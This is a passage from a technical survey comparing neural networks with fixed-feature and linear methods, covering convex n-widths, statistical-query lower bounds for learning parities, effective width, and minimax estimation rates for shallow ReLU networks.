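Mao and Xu argue from their results that the networks' dimension-independent rates come from the small size of the target class, not from the architecture. In ten dimensions, the variation ball of ReLU neurons has entropy numbers of the same order as the class of functions with 6.5 derivatives (half-derivatives can be defined through Fourier coefficients). On that smooth class, ReLU neurons with fixed, evenly spread input weights achieve the same rate, $N^{-0.65}$, as trained neurons on the variation ball.

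This is a fair warning against comparing networks on one class with polynomials on another, but networks still have an advantage over fixed features on the same class. On the variation ball, the best fixed features achieve only $N^{-0.15}$, the rate for functions with 1.5 derivatives, even though the ball is about as small as a class of very smooth functions.

Parities show how far apart the two measures can be. Specifying a parity of 20 bits takes 20 bits, one for each input. By the sampling argument, an average of 100 parities, each with a plus or minus sign, can approximate any target in their convex hull to within a root-mean-square error of 0.1. Describing this average takes 21 bits per parity, or 2,100 bits, while fixed features need about 1.04 million coefficients for the same error. A ReLU network can compute the average with at most 2,000 neurons, whose input weights are all 0 or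 −1/2, so it doesn't need high precision either.

Still, counting bits leaves out the number of fixed features, which the Kolmogorov width includes. We could keep all 1,048,576 parities as a fixed list and store only which 100 of them to use. This also takes 2,100 bits, since the description of the target does not include the list. This method needs no trained neurons, but it has to be able to search and evaluate a list that doubles in length with each additional input. A network can instead build the parities it needs from its weights.

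### Which classes suit a few fixed features?

In some high-dimensional problems, such as recognising faces, combinations of a small set of features work well. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers*, ask the converse question of which classes of functions allow this.

The starting point is the convex n-width, the worst-case error of the best n features when the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at most 1. For a bounded class, this equals the Kolmogorov width, because the features can have any size and we can make them larger and the coefficients smaller.

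Let $\mathcal N(\varepsilon,S)$ be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set S. Baxter and Bartlett look for the set that is easiest to cover among all those whose closed symmetric convex hull contains the class:

$$\mathcal N_{\mathrm{co}}(\varepsilon,F)=\min\{\mathcal N(\varepsilon,S):\ \text{the hull of }S\text{ contains }F\}.$$

They call such a set a convex core of the class. They prove that $\mathcal N_{\mathrm{co}}$ features are enough to reach an error of ε, and that fewer than $\mathcal N_{\mathrm{co}}-1$ features are too few. So the covering number of the core determines the number of features needed almost exactly.

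This many features are enough, because we can use the centres of the balls as features. Every point in the core is within ε of a centre, so every function in its hull is within ε of a weighted sum of centres. Conversely, suppose that n features approximate every target to within ε. For any target, we can shift each feature, and the zero function, by at most ε so that their weighted sum is exactly the target. The hull of the n + 1 balls of radius ε around the features and zero therefore contains the whole class.

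The number of fixed features needed can be far larger than the number of bits. If K balls cover the dictionary, log₂ K bits are enough to specify a ball that contains any given unit, but a linear method may need nearly K features. For the parities of d bits, K is $2^d$ when the radius is small enough, so specifying a ball takes d bits, while a linear method needs about $2^d$ features. Fixed features are practical when K is small.

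For neural networks, the single neurons are one possible core, so their covering number gives an upper bound on the number of features. Baxter and Bartlett could not show that it also gives a lower bound. It does give one, up to constants, for step neurons, because a grid of them achieves the best possible rate. The lower bound fails for ReLU neurons, because covering them one by one gives only $n^{-1/d}$, which is worse than the exact rate, so the class must have a smaller core.

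The covering number can also be small when the input dimension is large. Suppose each unit depends on k parameters between 0 and 1, and changing the parameters by a distance h changes the unit by at most h. Baxter and Bartlett show that n fixed features then achieve an error of about $n^{-1/k}$ on the whole variation ball, whatever the number of inputs. For example, units that respond to a million-pixel image might differ only in three such parameters, such as the horizontal position, vertical position and size of the shape they detect. About 1,000 fixed features are then enough for an error of 0.1.

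## From approximation to learning: what the bound says about training

The claim that neural networks beat fixed features can mean that some small network approximates the target, that a training algorithm finds such a network in reasonable time, or that every linear method of a given size fails. The Kolmogorov width proves only that linear methods fail. Barron's sampling argument and the zigzag construction for parities prove that small networks exist. None of these results shows that training finds them. For parities, that depends on the algorithm and the inputs.

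Parities are easy to learn when all the labels are correct. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each labelled example is a linear equation, modulo 2, whose unknowns mark which bits are relevant. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples almost always determine the parity, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a million operations. This method fails if some labels are wrong. Hsu notes that no efficient algorithm is known for that case when the inputs are random, and that researchers conjecture that none exists. Gradient training has trouble even when all the labels are correct, because it uses only averages over the examples.

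### Why noisy gradients miss a parity

Suppose we train a network $f_\theta$ on half the mean squared error. The derivative with respect to one parameter is

$$\mathbb E[f_\theta(x)\,q(x)]-\mathbb E[y\,q(x)],\qquad q=\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

For a given input distribution, only the second term depends on the target, and it does so through correlations with known functions q. In practice we estimate these correlations from examples, which adds error. The statistical-query model keeps only this feature of training. The learner chooses a function q and receives its correlation with the target to within a tolerance τ.

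Let the target be one of N orthonormal functions, and let q have length at most 1. By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations of q with all N functions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them are as large as τ in absolute value. For every other target, zero is an acceptable answer. If all the answers are zero, each query rules out at most 1/τ² targets. Singh and colleagues give this standard argument in full and conclude that the learner needs at least

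$$(N-1)\,\tau^2$$

queries. With fewer, at least two targets fit all the answers. They are √2 apart, so whatever function the learner returns has a squared error of at least 1/2 on one of them.

The counting argument for the width used the same inequality, with features in place of queries. For the parities of 100 bits and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ queries. Training a network with a billion parameters uses a billion queries per step, so it would need more than 10¹⁷ steps.

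For parities of three of the 100 bits, N is 161,700 and the bound is 17 queries. Training can succeed here. Singh and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Barak and others that networks learn parities of a fixed number of bits in polynomial time, with a number of neurons that does not depend on d.

The bound has two limitations. First, it concerns the worst parity in the class, so it does not rule out a network that happens to start near the right one. However, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, shows that perturbed gradient training from an ordinary Gaussian initialisation can fail on a single fixed parity too. Second, the statistical-query model allows the worst possible error within the tolerance, whereas real sampling errors are random, and this difference matters when training on one example at a time. *Quantifying the Benefit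 of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) cites a universality result by Abbe and Sandon, which shows that stochastic gradient descent on specially built networks can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn. Whether ordinary networks can overcome the statistical-query bound in this way is open.

### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

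To prove that training beats fixed features, we need a problem where we can identify the relevant bits from the gradient but linear methods still fail. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) constructs one by changing the input distribution. The target is the parity of k bits, with k odd. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are uniform.

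When the k bits are equal, the parity equals their common value. The product of a relevant bit and the label therefore averages 1 on this half of the inputs and 0 on the uniform half, or 1/2 overall. For an irrelevant bit, the average is 0.

Linear methods gain little from this, because they must still fit the parity on the uniform half. By the counting argument, n fixed features leave a squared error of at least

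$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{n}{\binom dk}\Big)$$

on at least one of the parities. Daniely and Malach prove a similar bound for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is common in classification. If the features take values between −1 and 1, the coefficient vector has length at most B, and k is at most d/16, then some parity has a loss of at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\sqrt n\,B}{2^k\sqrt2}.$$

For k = 30, d = 480, a million features and B = 1,000, this is 0.499. Predicting with a single relevant bit already gives a loss of 1/2.

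The network has one hidden layer, and training follows the exact gradient over the whole distribution. The first step does nearly all of the feature learning. On the uniform half, the gradient is close to zero for most initial weights, again by Bessel's inequality, and on the other half it is large only for the relevant bits. After this step, at least about one neuron in $14\sqrt k$ approximately computes a function of the sum of the relevant bits. The output layer can combine such neurons into the parity, much as in the zigzag construction. The hidden weights barely move during the remaining steps, so training is then close to a linear method whose features already suit the target.

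The guarantee for 2q neurons and T steps is an error of at most order

$$\frac{k^{10}}{q}+\frac{k^8}{\sqrt q}+\frac{qk}{\sqrt d}+\frac{k^2\sqrt q}{T}.$$

For this to be small, q must be much larger than $k^{16}$ and $\sqrt d$ must be much larger than qk, so d must be much larger than $k^{34}$. Even for k = 3, that is more than 10¹⁶ bits, ignoring constants. If k grows as fast as this condition allows, the number of fixed features needed grows faster than any polynomial in d but more slowly than an exponential in d. The theorem proves that a gap exists, but it doesn't apply to networks of realistic size.

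Daniely and Malach therefore also ran an experiment in which models had to decide whether the sum of k handwritten digits, shown in a strip, was even or odd. They compared a network of 512 ReLU neurons with random-feature models of 512 features and with a linearised version of the network. For one digit, all the models did about equally well. For three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the others were barely better than chance. More features might have improved the random-feature models, but the linearised network failed even with about 1.2 million parameters.

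### How small a signal training can amplify

In that problem, a linear method can at least fit half the inputs. Malach and colleagues asked whether training can succeed when fixed features do hardly better than the zero function, which has a squared error of 1 on any parity.

In their first example, the inputs are uniform with probability 1 − α. With probability α, each bit is independently +1 three times out of four. The label is always the parity of k unknown bits. The product of a bit and the label then averages $\alpha/2^{k-1}$ for a relevant bit and a quarter of that for an irrelevant one. By the counting argument on the uniform part, n fixed features leave a squared error of at least

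$$1-\alpha-\frac{n}{\binom dk}$$

on some parity. For d = 1,024, k = 10 and α = 0.01, there are about 3 × 10²³ parities, so even a trillion features leave an error of about 0.99.

Malach and colleagues built a network that outputs a weighted sum of the bits when all its weights are small. When some weights are large, it outputs the parity of the corresponding bits. One gradient step makes exactly the weights on the relevant bits large, and the error drops to zero. The gradient must be accurate to within $\alpha/2^k$, which is about 0.00001 here. Estimating all 1,024 components to that accuracy takes on the order of a trillion examples. If k grows like log d, the number of examples is polynomial in d, but the number of fixed features needed is not.

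The construction includes a ready-made module for computing parities. An experiment tested whether an ordinary network of 128 ReLU neurons could learn parities of 7 out of 128 bits without such a module. Training succeeded for positive α. There are about 95 billion such parities, and the network's tangent kernel has only about 17,000 features, so the lower bound implies that the kernel stays close to chance.

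The small signal turns out to be necessary if the network outputs zero before training. Let C be a bound on the combined size of the network's output and its gradient, and suppose that gradient descent with precision τ is guaranteed to beat the zero function. Then some function in the tangent kernel's space has a squared error of at most

$$1-\frac{\tau^2}{C^2}.$$

If the first gradient were shorter than τ, zero would be an acceptable estimate of it, and training with that estimate would never move. For training to succeed, the first gradient must therefore have length at least τ. A short gradient step then gives a function of the tangent kernel that predicts better than the zero function. In this setting, feature learning increases an advantage that the fixed features already have.

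This is no longer true if the network starts with a nonzero output. In the second example of Malach and colleagues, with probability 1 − α the input bits are uniform and the label is the parity of the relevant ones. Otherwise the input is one fixed list, with +1 at every relevant bit and −1 everywhere else, and the label is a coin toss. No single bit is correlated with the label, but the relevant bits can be identified from the inputs alone, since they average α and the others average −α. If the network starts with the output −1, its gradient depends on these averages through the term $\mathbb E[f_\theta q]$, and one step brings its squared error down to 2α. A kernel chosen in advance can beat the zero function by more than an exponentially small amount only if it has exponentially many features and also uses functions of exponentially large norm.

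Hsu's bound on the number of examples does not apply here, because it assumes that the training inputs carry no information about the target. If we can choose the kernel after seeing the input distribution, the problem is trivial: we identify the relevant bits and use their parity as the only feature. Malach and colleagues prove a weaker but general result. Whenever gradient descent succeeds, some randomly chosen tangent kernel that depends on the input distribution has at least a small advantage over predicting zero.

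### The effective width of a network's own features

Singh and colleagues apply the width to the hidden neurons of a single network instead of a class of targets. Each neuron computes a function of the input, and the network's effective width is the smallest dimension of a linear space that comes within δ of all these functions. A thousand neurons that compute nearly the same function have an effective width of 1, if δ is not too small.

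They measure the distance δ in the variation norm, the smallest total of absolute coefficients with which neurons can represent a function. The reason is that gradients involve derivatives. For a hidden layer of neurons σ(w·x), the target-dependent part of the gradient consists of correlations of the label with the functions

$$x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

An error with a small root-mean-square size can have a huge derivative if it oscillates quickly. If the error has a small variation norm, however, it is a combination of neurons with small coefficients, so its derivative is also small.

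Suppose n functions $v_1,\dots,v_n$ span a space close to all the neurons σ(w·x). The derivative of σ(w·x) with respect to $x_j$ is $w_j\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, so if some weight $w_j$ is large enough to divide by, σ′(w·x) is close to the span of the derivatives of the $v$'s. Multiplying these derivatives by each $x_i$ gives at most d²n functions, whose span is close to the gradient queries $x_i\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ for such neurons. If all the weights of a neuron are tiny, σ′(w·x) is almost constant, so its gradient queries are close to the span of the d functions $x_i$. Together, these functions span a space of dimension at most d²n + d that is close to every gradient query.

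Now the statistical-query argument applies to dimensions instead of individual queries. Queries that lie close to an R-dimensional space can detect at most about R/τ² of N orthonormal targets. If two targets remain undetected, an all-zero gradient is an acceptable answer for both. Singh and colleagues consider learners that leave the hidden weights unchanged when this happens, so such a learner stays where it started. To learn every target to a squared error below 1/2, its initial effective width must therefore be at least of order

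$$\frac{N\tau^2}{d^2},$$

with δ of order $\tau^2/\sqrt d$. For the parities of k bits, with k fixed, this is of order $d^{k-2}\tau^2$. Representing any one of these parities takes only k + 1 tanh neurons. For d = 100, k = 5 and τ = 0.1, the formula $N\tau^2/d^2$ gives an initial effective width of at least 75, ignoring the constant, although 6 neurons are enough once we know the relevant bits. For k = 3 the same formula gives less than 1, so it rules out nothing.

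Parities allow a sharper result. Changing the sign of a weight does not change the size of any correlation with a parity, so we can replace all the weights by their absolute values. A single derivative, in the direction that increases all the inputs together, then replaces d separate ones. The effective width of these modified neurons must be at least of order $N\tau^2/d$, which for fixed k is of order $d^{k-1}\tau^2$. With d = 100, k = 3 and τ = 0.1, $N\tau^2/d$ is about 16.

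Singh and colleagues show that this is nearly enough. In their construction, each neuron adds up a pool of s bits, and the pools are chosen so that every set of k − 1 bits lies in at least one of them. Smaller pools give stronger correlations, of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$, but require more neurons. A single neuron that adds up all the bits can identify the parity if τ is below about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, while a constant τ requires on the order of $d^{k-1}$ neurons. Between these extremes, the number of neurons matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound for networks with weights of both signs is smaller by a factor of d, and it is unknown whether such networks can manage with fewer neurons.

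Averaging over m examples gives a precision of about $1/\sqrt m$, so the result suggests a trade-off between effective width and training time, whose product is at least of order $d^{k-1}$. Singh and colleagues tested this for k = 3 and d = 5, 7, 9 and 11 by estimating the effective width at every step and adding up the estimates until the network was accurate. Divided by d², the totals were roughly the same for all four dimensions, as predicted. The width at any one step was less regular. With small initial weights it hardly rose during training, but those runs could make up for the low width by taking longer.

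For d = 10, networks with a larger average effective width fitted the training data faster, but beyond a certain point they took longer to become accurate on new data. Singh and colleagues suspect that the output layer then fits the examples before the hidden layer has found the relevant bits. The experiments are weak evidence for the exact exponent because they cover only a small range of dimensions and their estimates of the effective width are upper bounds.

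### Learning from noisy labels

Statisticians compare networks and linear methods by the number of examples they need when the labels contain random noise. An estimator is linear in the labels if it has the form

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,g_i(x),$$

where m is the number of examples and the functions $g_i$ may depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Least squares with fixed features is an example, and so is kernel regression with a penalty on the squared norm.

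A linear estimator has the same worst-case mean squared error on a class as on its convex hull, just as a class and its hull have the same width. Noise contributes the same amount of error for every target. The rest of the error is the squared norm of a function that depends linearly on the target, so the error for an average of several targets is no larger than the largest error among them. *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (2020) attributes the slow rates of linear estimators to this property, since the hull can be much larger than the class. *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* (2022) uses it to show that linear estimators suffer from the curse of dimensionality when the target is a small ReLU network.

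For the variation ball of ReLU neurons, Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, found rates for both kinds of method. For fixed d, the mean squared error falls as

$$m^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}\ \text{for networks,}\qquad\text{and no faster than}\quad m^{-3/(d+3)}\ \text{for linear estimators.}$$

The rate for networks holds up to logarithmic factors, and no method has a better exponent. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* (2023) derives the same limit from the metric entropy of the variation ball.

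A rough calculation recovers both exponents from the approximation rates. Fitting n coefficients to m noisy labels adds a squared error of about n/m. The squared width of the ball is of order $n^{-3/d}$. Setting the two equal gives $n=m^{d/(d+3)}$ and a squared error of order $m^{-3/(d+3)}$. For networks, the squared approximation error is $n^{-1-3/d}$, and the same calculation gives $m^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$. With ten inputs, making the squared error ten times smaller takes about 59 times as many examples for a network and at least about 22,000 times as many for a linear estimator, ignoring constants and logarithms.

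Barron had made this kind of calculation for his Fourier class in 1994. He bounded the mean squared error of a network with n neurons by a constant times

$$\frac{C^2}{n}+\frac{nd}{m}\log m,$$

which the best choice of n reduces to order $C\sqrt{(d/m)\log m}$. But his estimator is the network that fits the data best among all those on a fine grid of parameter values, and he gave no efficient way to find it.

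Parhi and Nowak's estimator is closer to ordinary training. It minimises the squared error on the data plus a penalty on the squared weights (weight decay). We can shift scale between a ReLU neuron's input weights and its output coefficient without changing the function it computes, so the two are balanced at the minimum and the penalty becomes proportional to $\sum_j|a_j|\|w_j\|$. The variation ball limits this same quantity. The guarantee covers only the global minimum, but gradient descent may stop elsewhere. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) reports that the favourable rate does not extend to all the minima where gradient descent can settle.

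### When the inputs have few dimensions

The input distribution can also make a class easy for fixed features. Suppose that 100 bits are copies of five fair bits, each repeated 20 times. Every parity of the 100 bits equals one of the 32 parities of the five, so 32 fixed features represent all 2¹⁰⁰ of them exactly. Hsu's theorem, which depends on the inner products between the parities, gives a lower bound of only about 5.7(1 − ε) features for a squared error of ε.

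The same thing happens with neurons. If inputs with 1,000 coordinates are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere of a three-dimensional subspace, a neuron's output depends only on the part of its weight vector inside that subspace. The neuron is then equivalent to one with three inputs. For ReLU neurons without biases, the nine spherical harmonics of degree 0, 1 and 2 leave a relative root-mean-square error of 0.09. When the inputs filled the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, 501,500 features left an error of 0.15.

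A kernel method can benefit from the subspace even when it is unknown. If the kernel depends only on x·x′, on these inputs it is identical to the same kernel in three dimensions.

Real data would lie near such a subspace rather than exactly on it. If every input is within 0.01 of its projection onto the subspace, replacing the input with its projection changes the output of a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 by at most 0.01. The nine features, computed from the projection, then have a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.046 on every such neuron, compared with 0.036 for inputs exactly on the subspace.

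With step neurons, we can't ignore small deviations from the subspace. If a neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to the subspace, its output depends only on the sign of the deviation along that vector, however small the deviation is. When the deviations are spread equally over the other 997 directions, approximating these neurons with fixed features is the same problem as approximating step neurons with 997 inputs.
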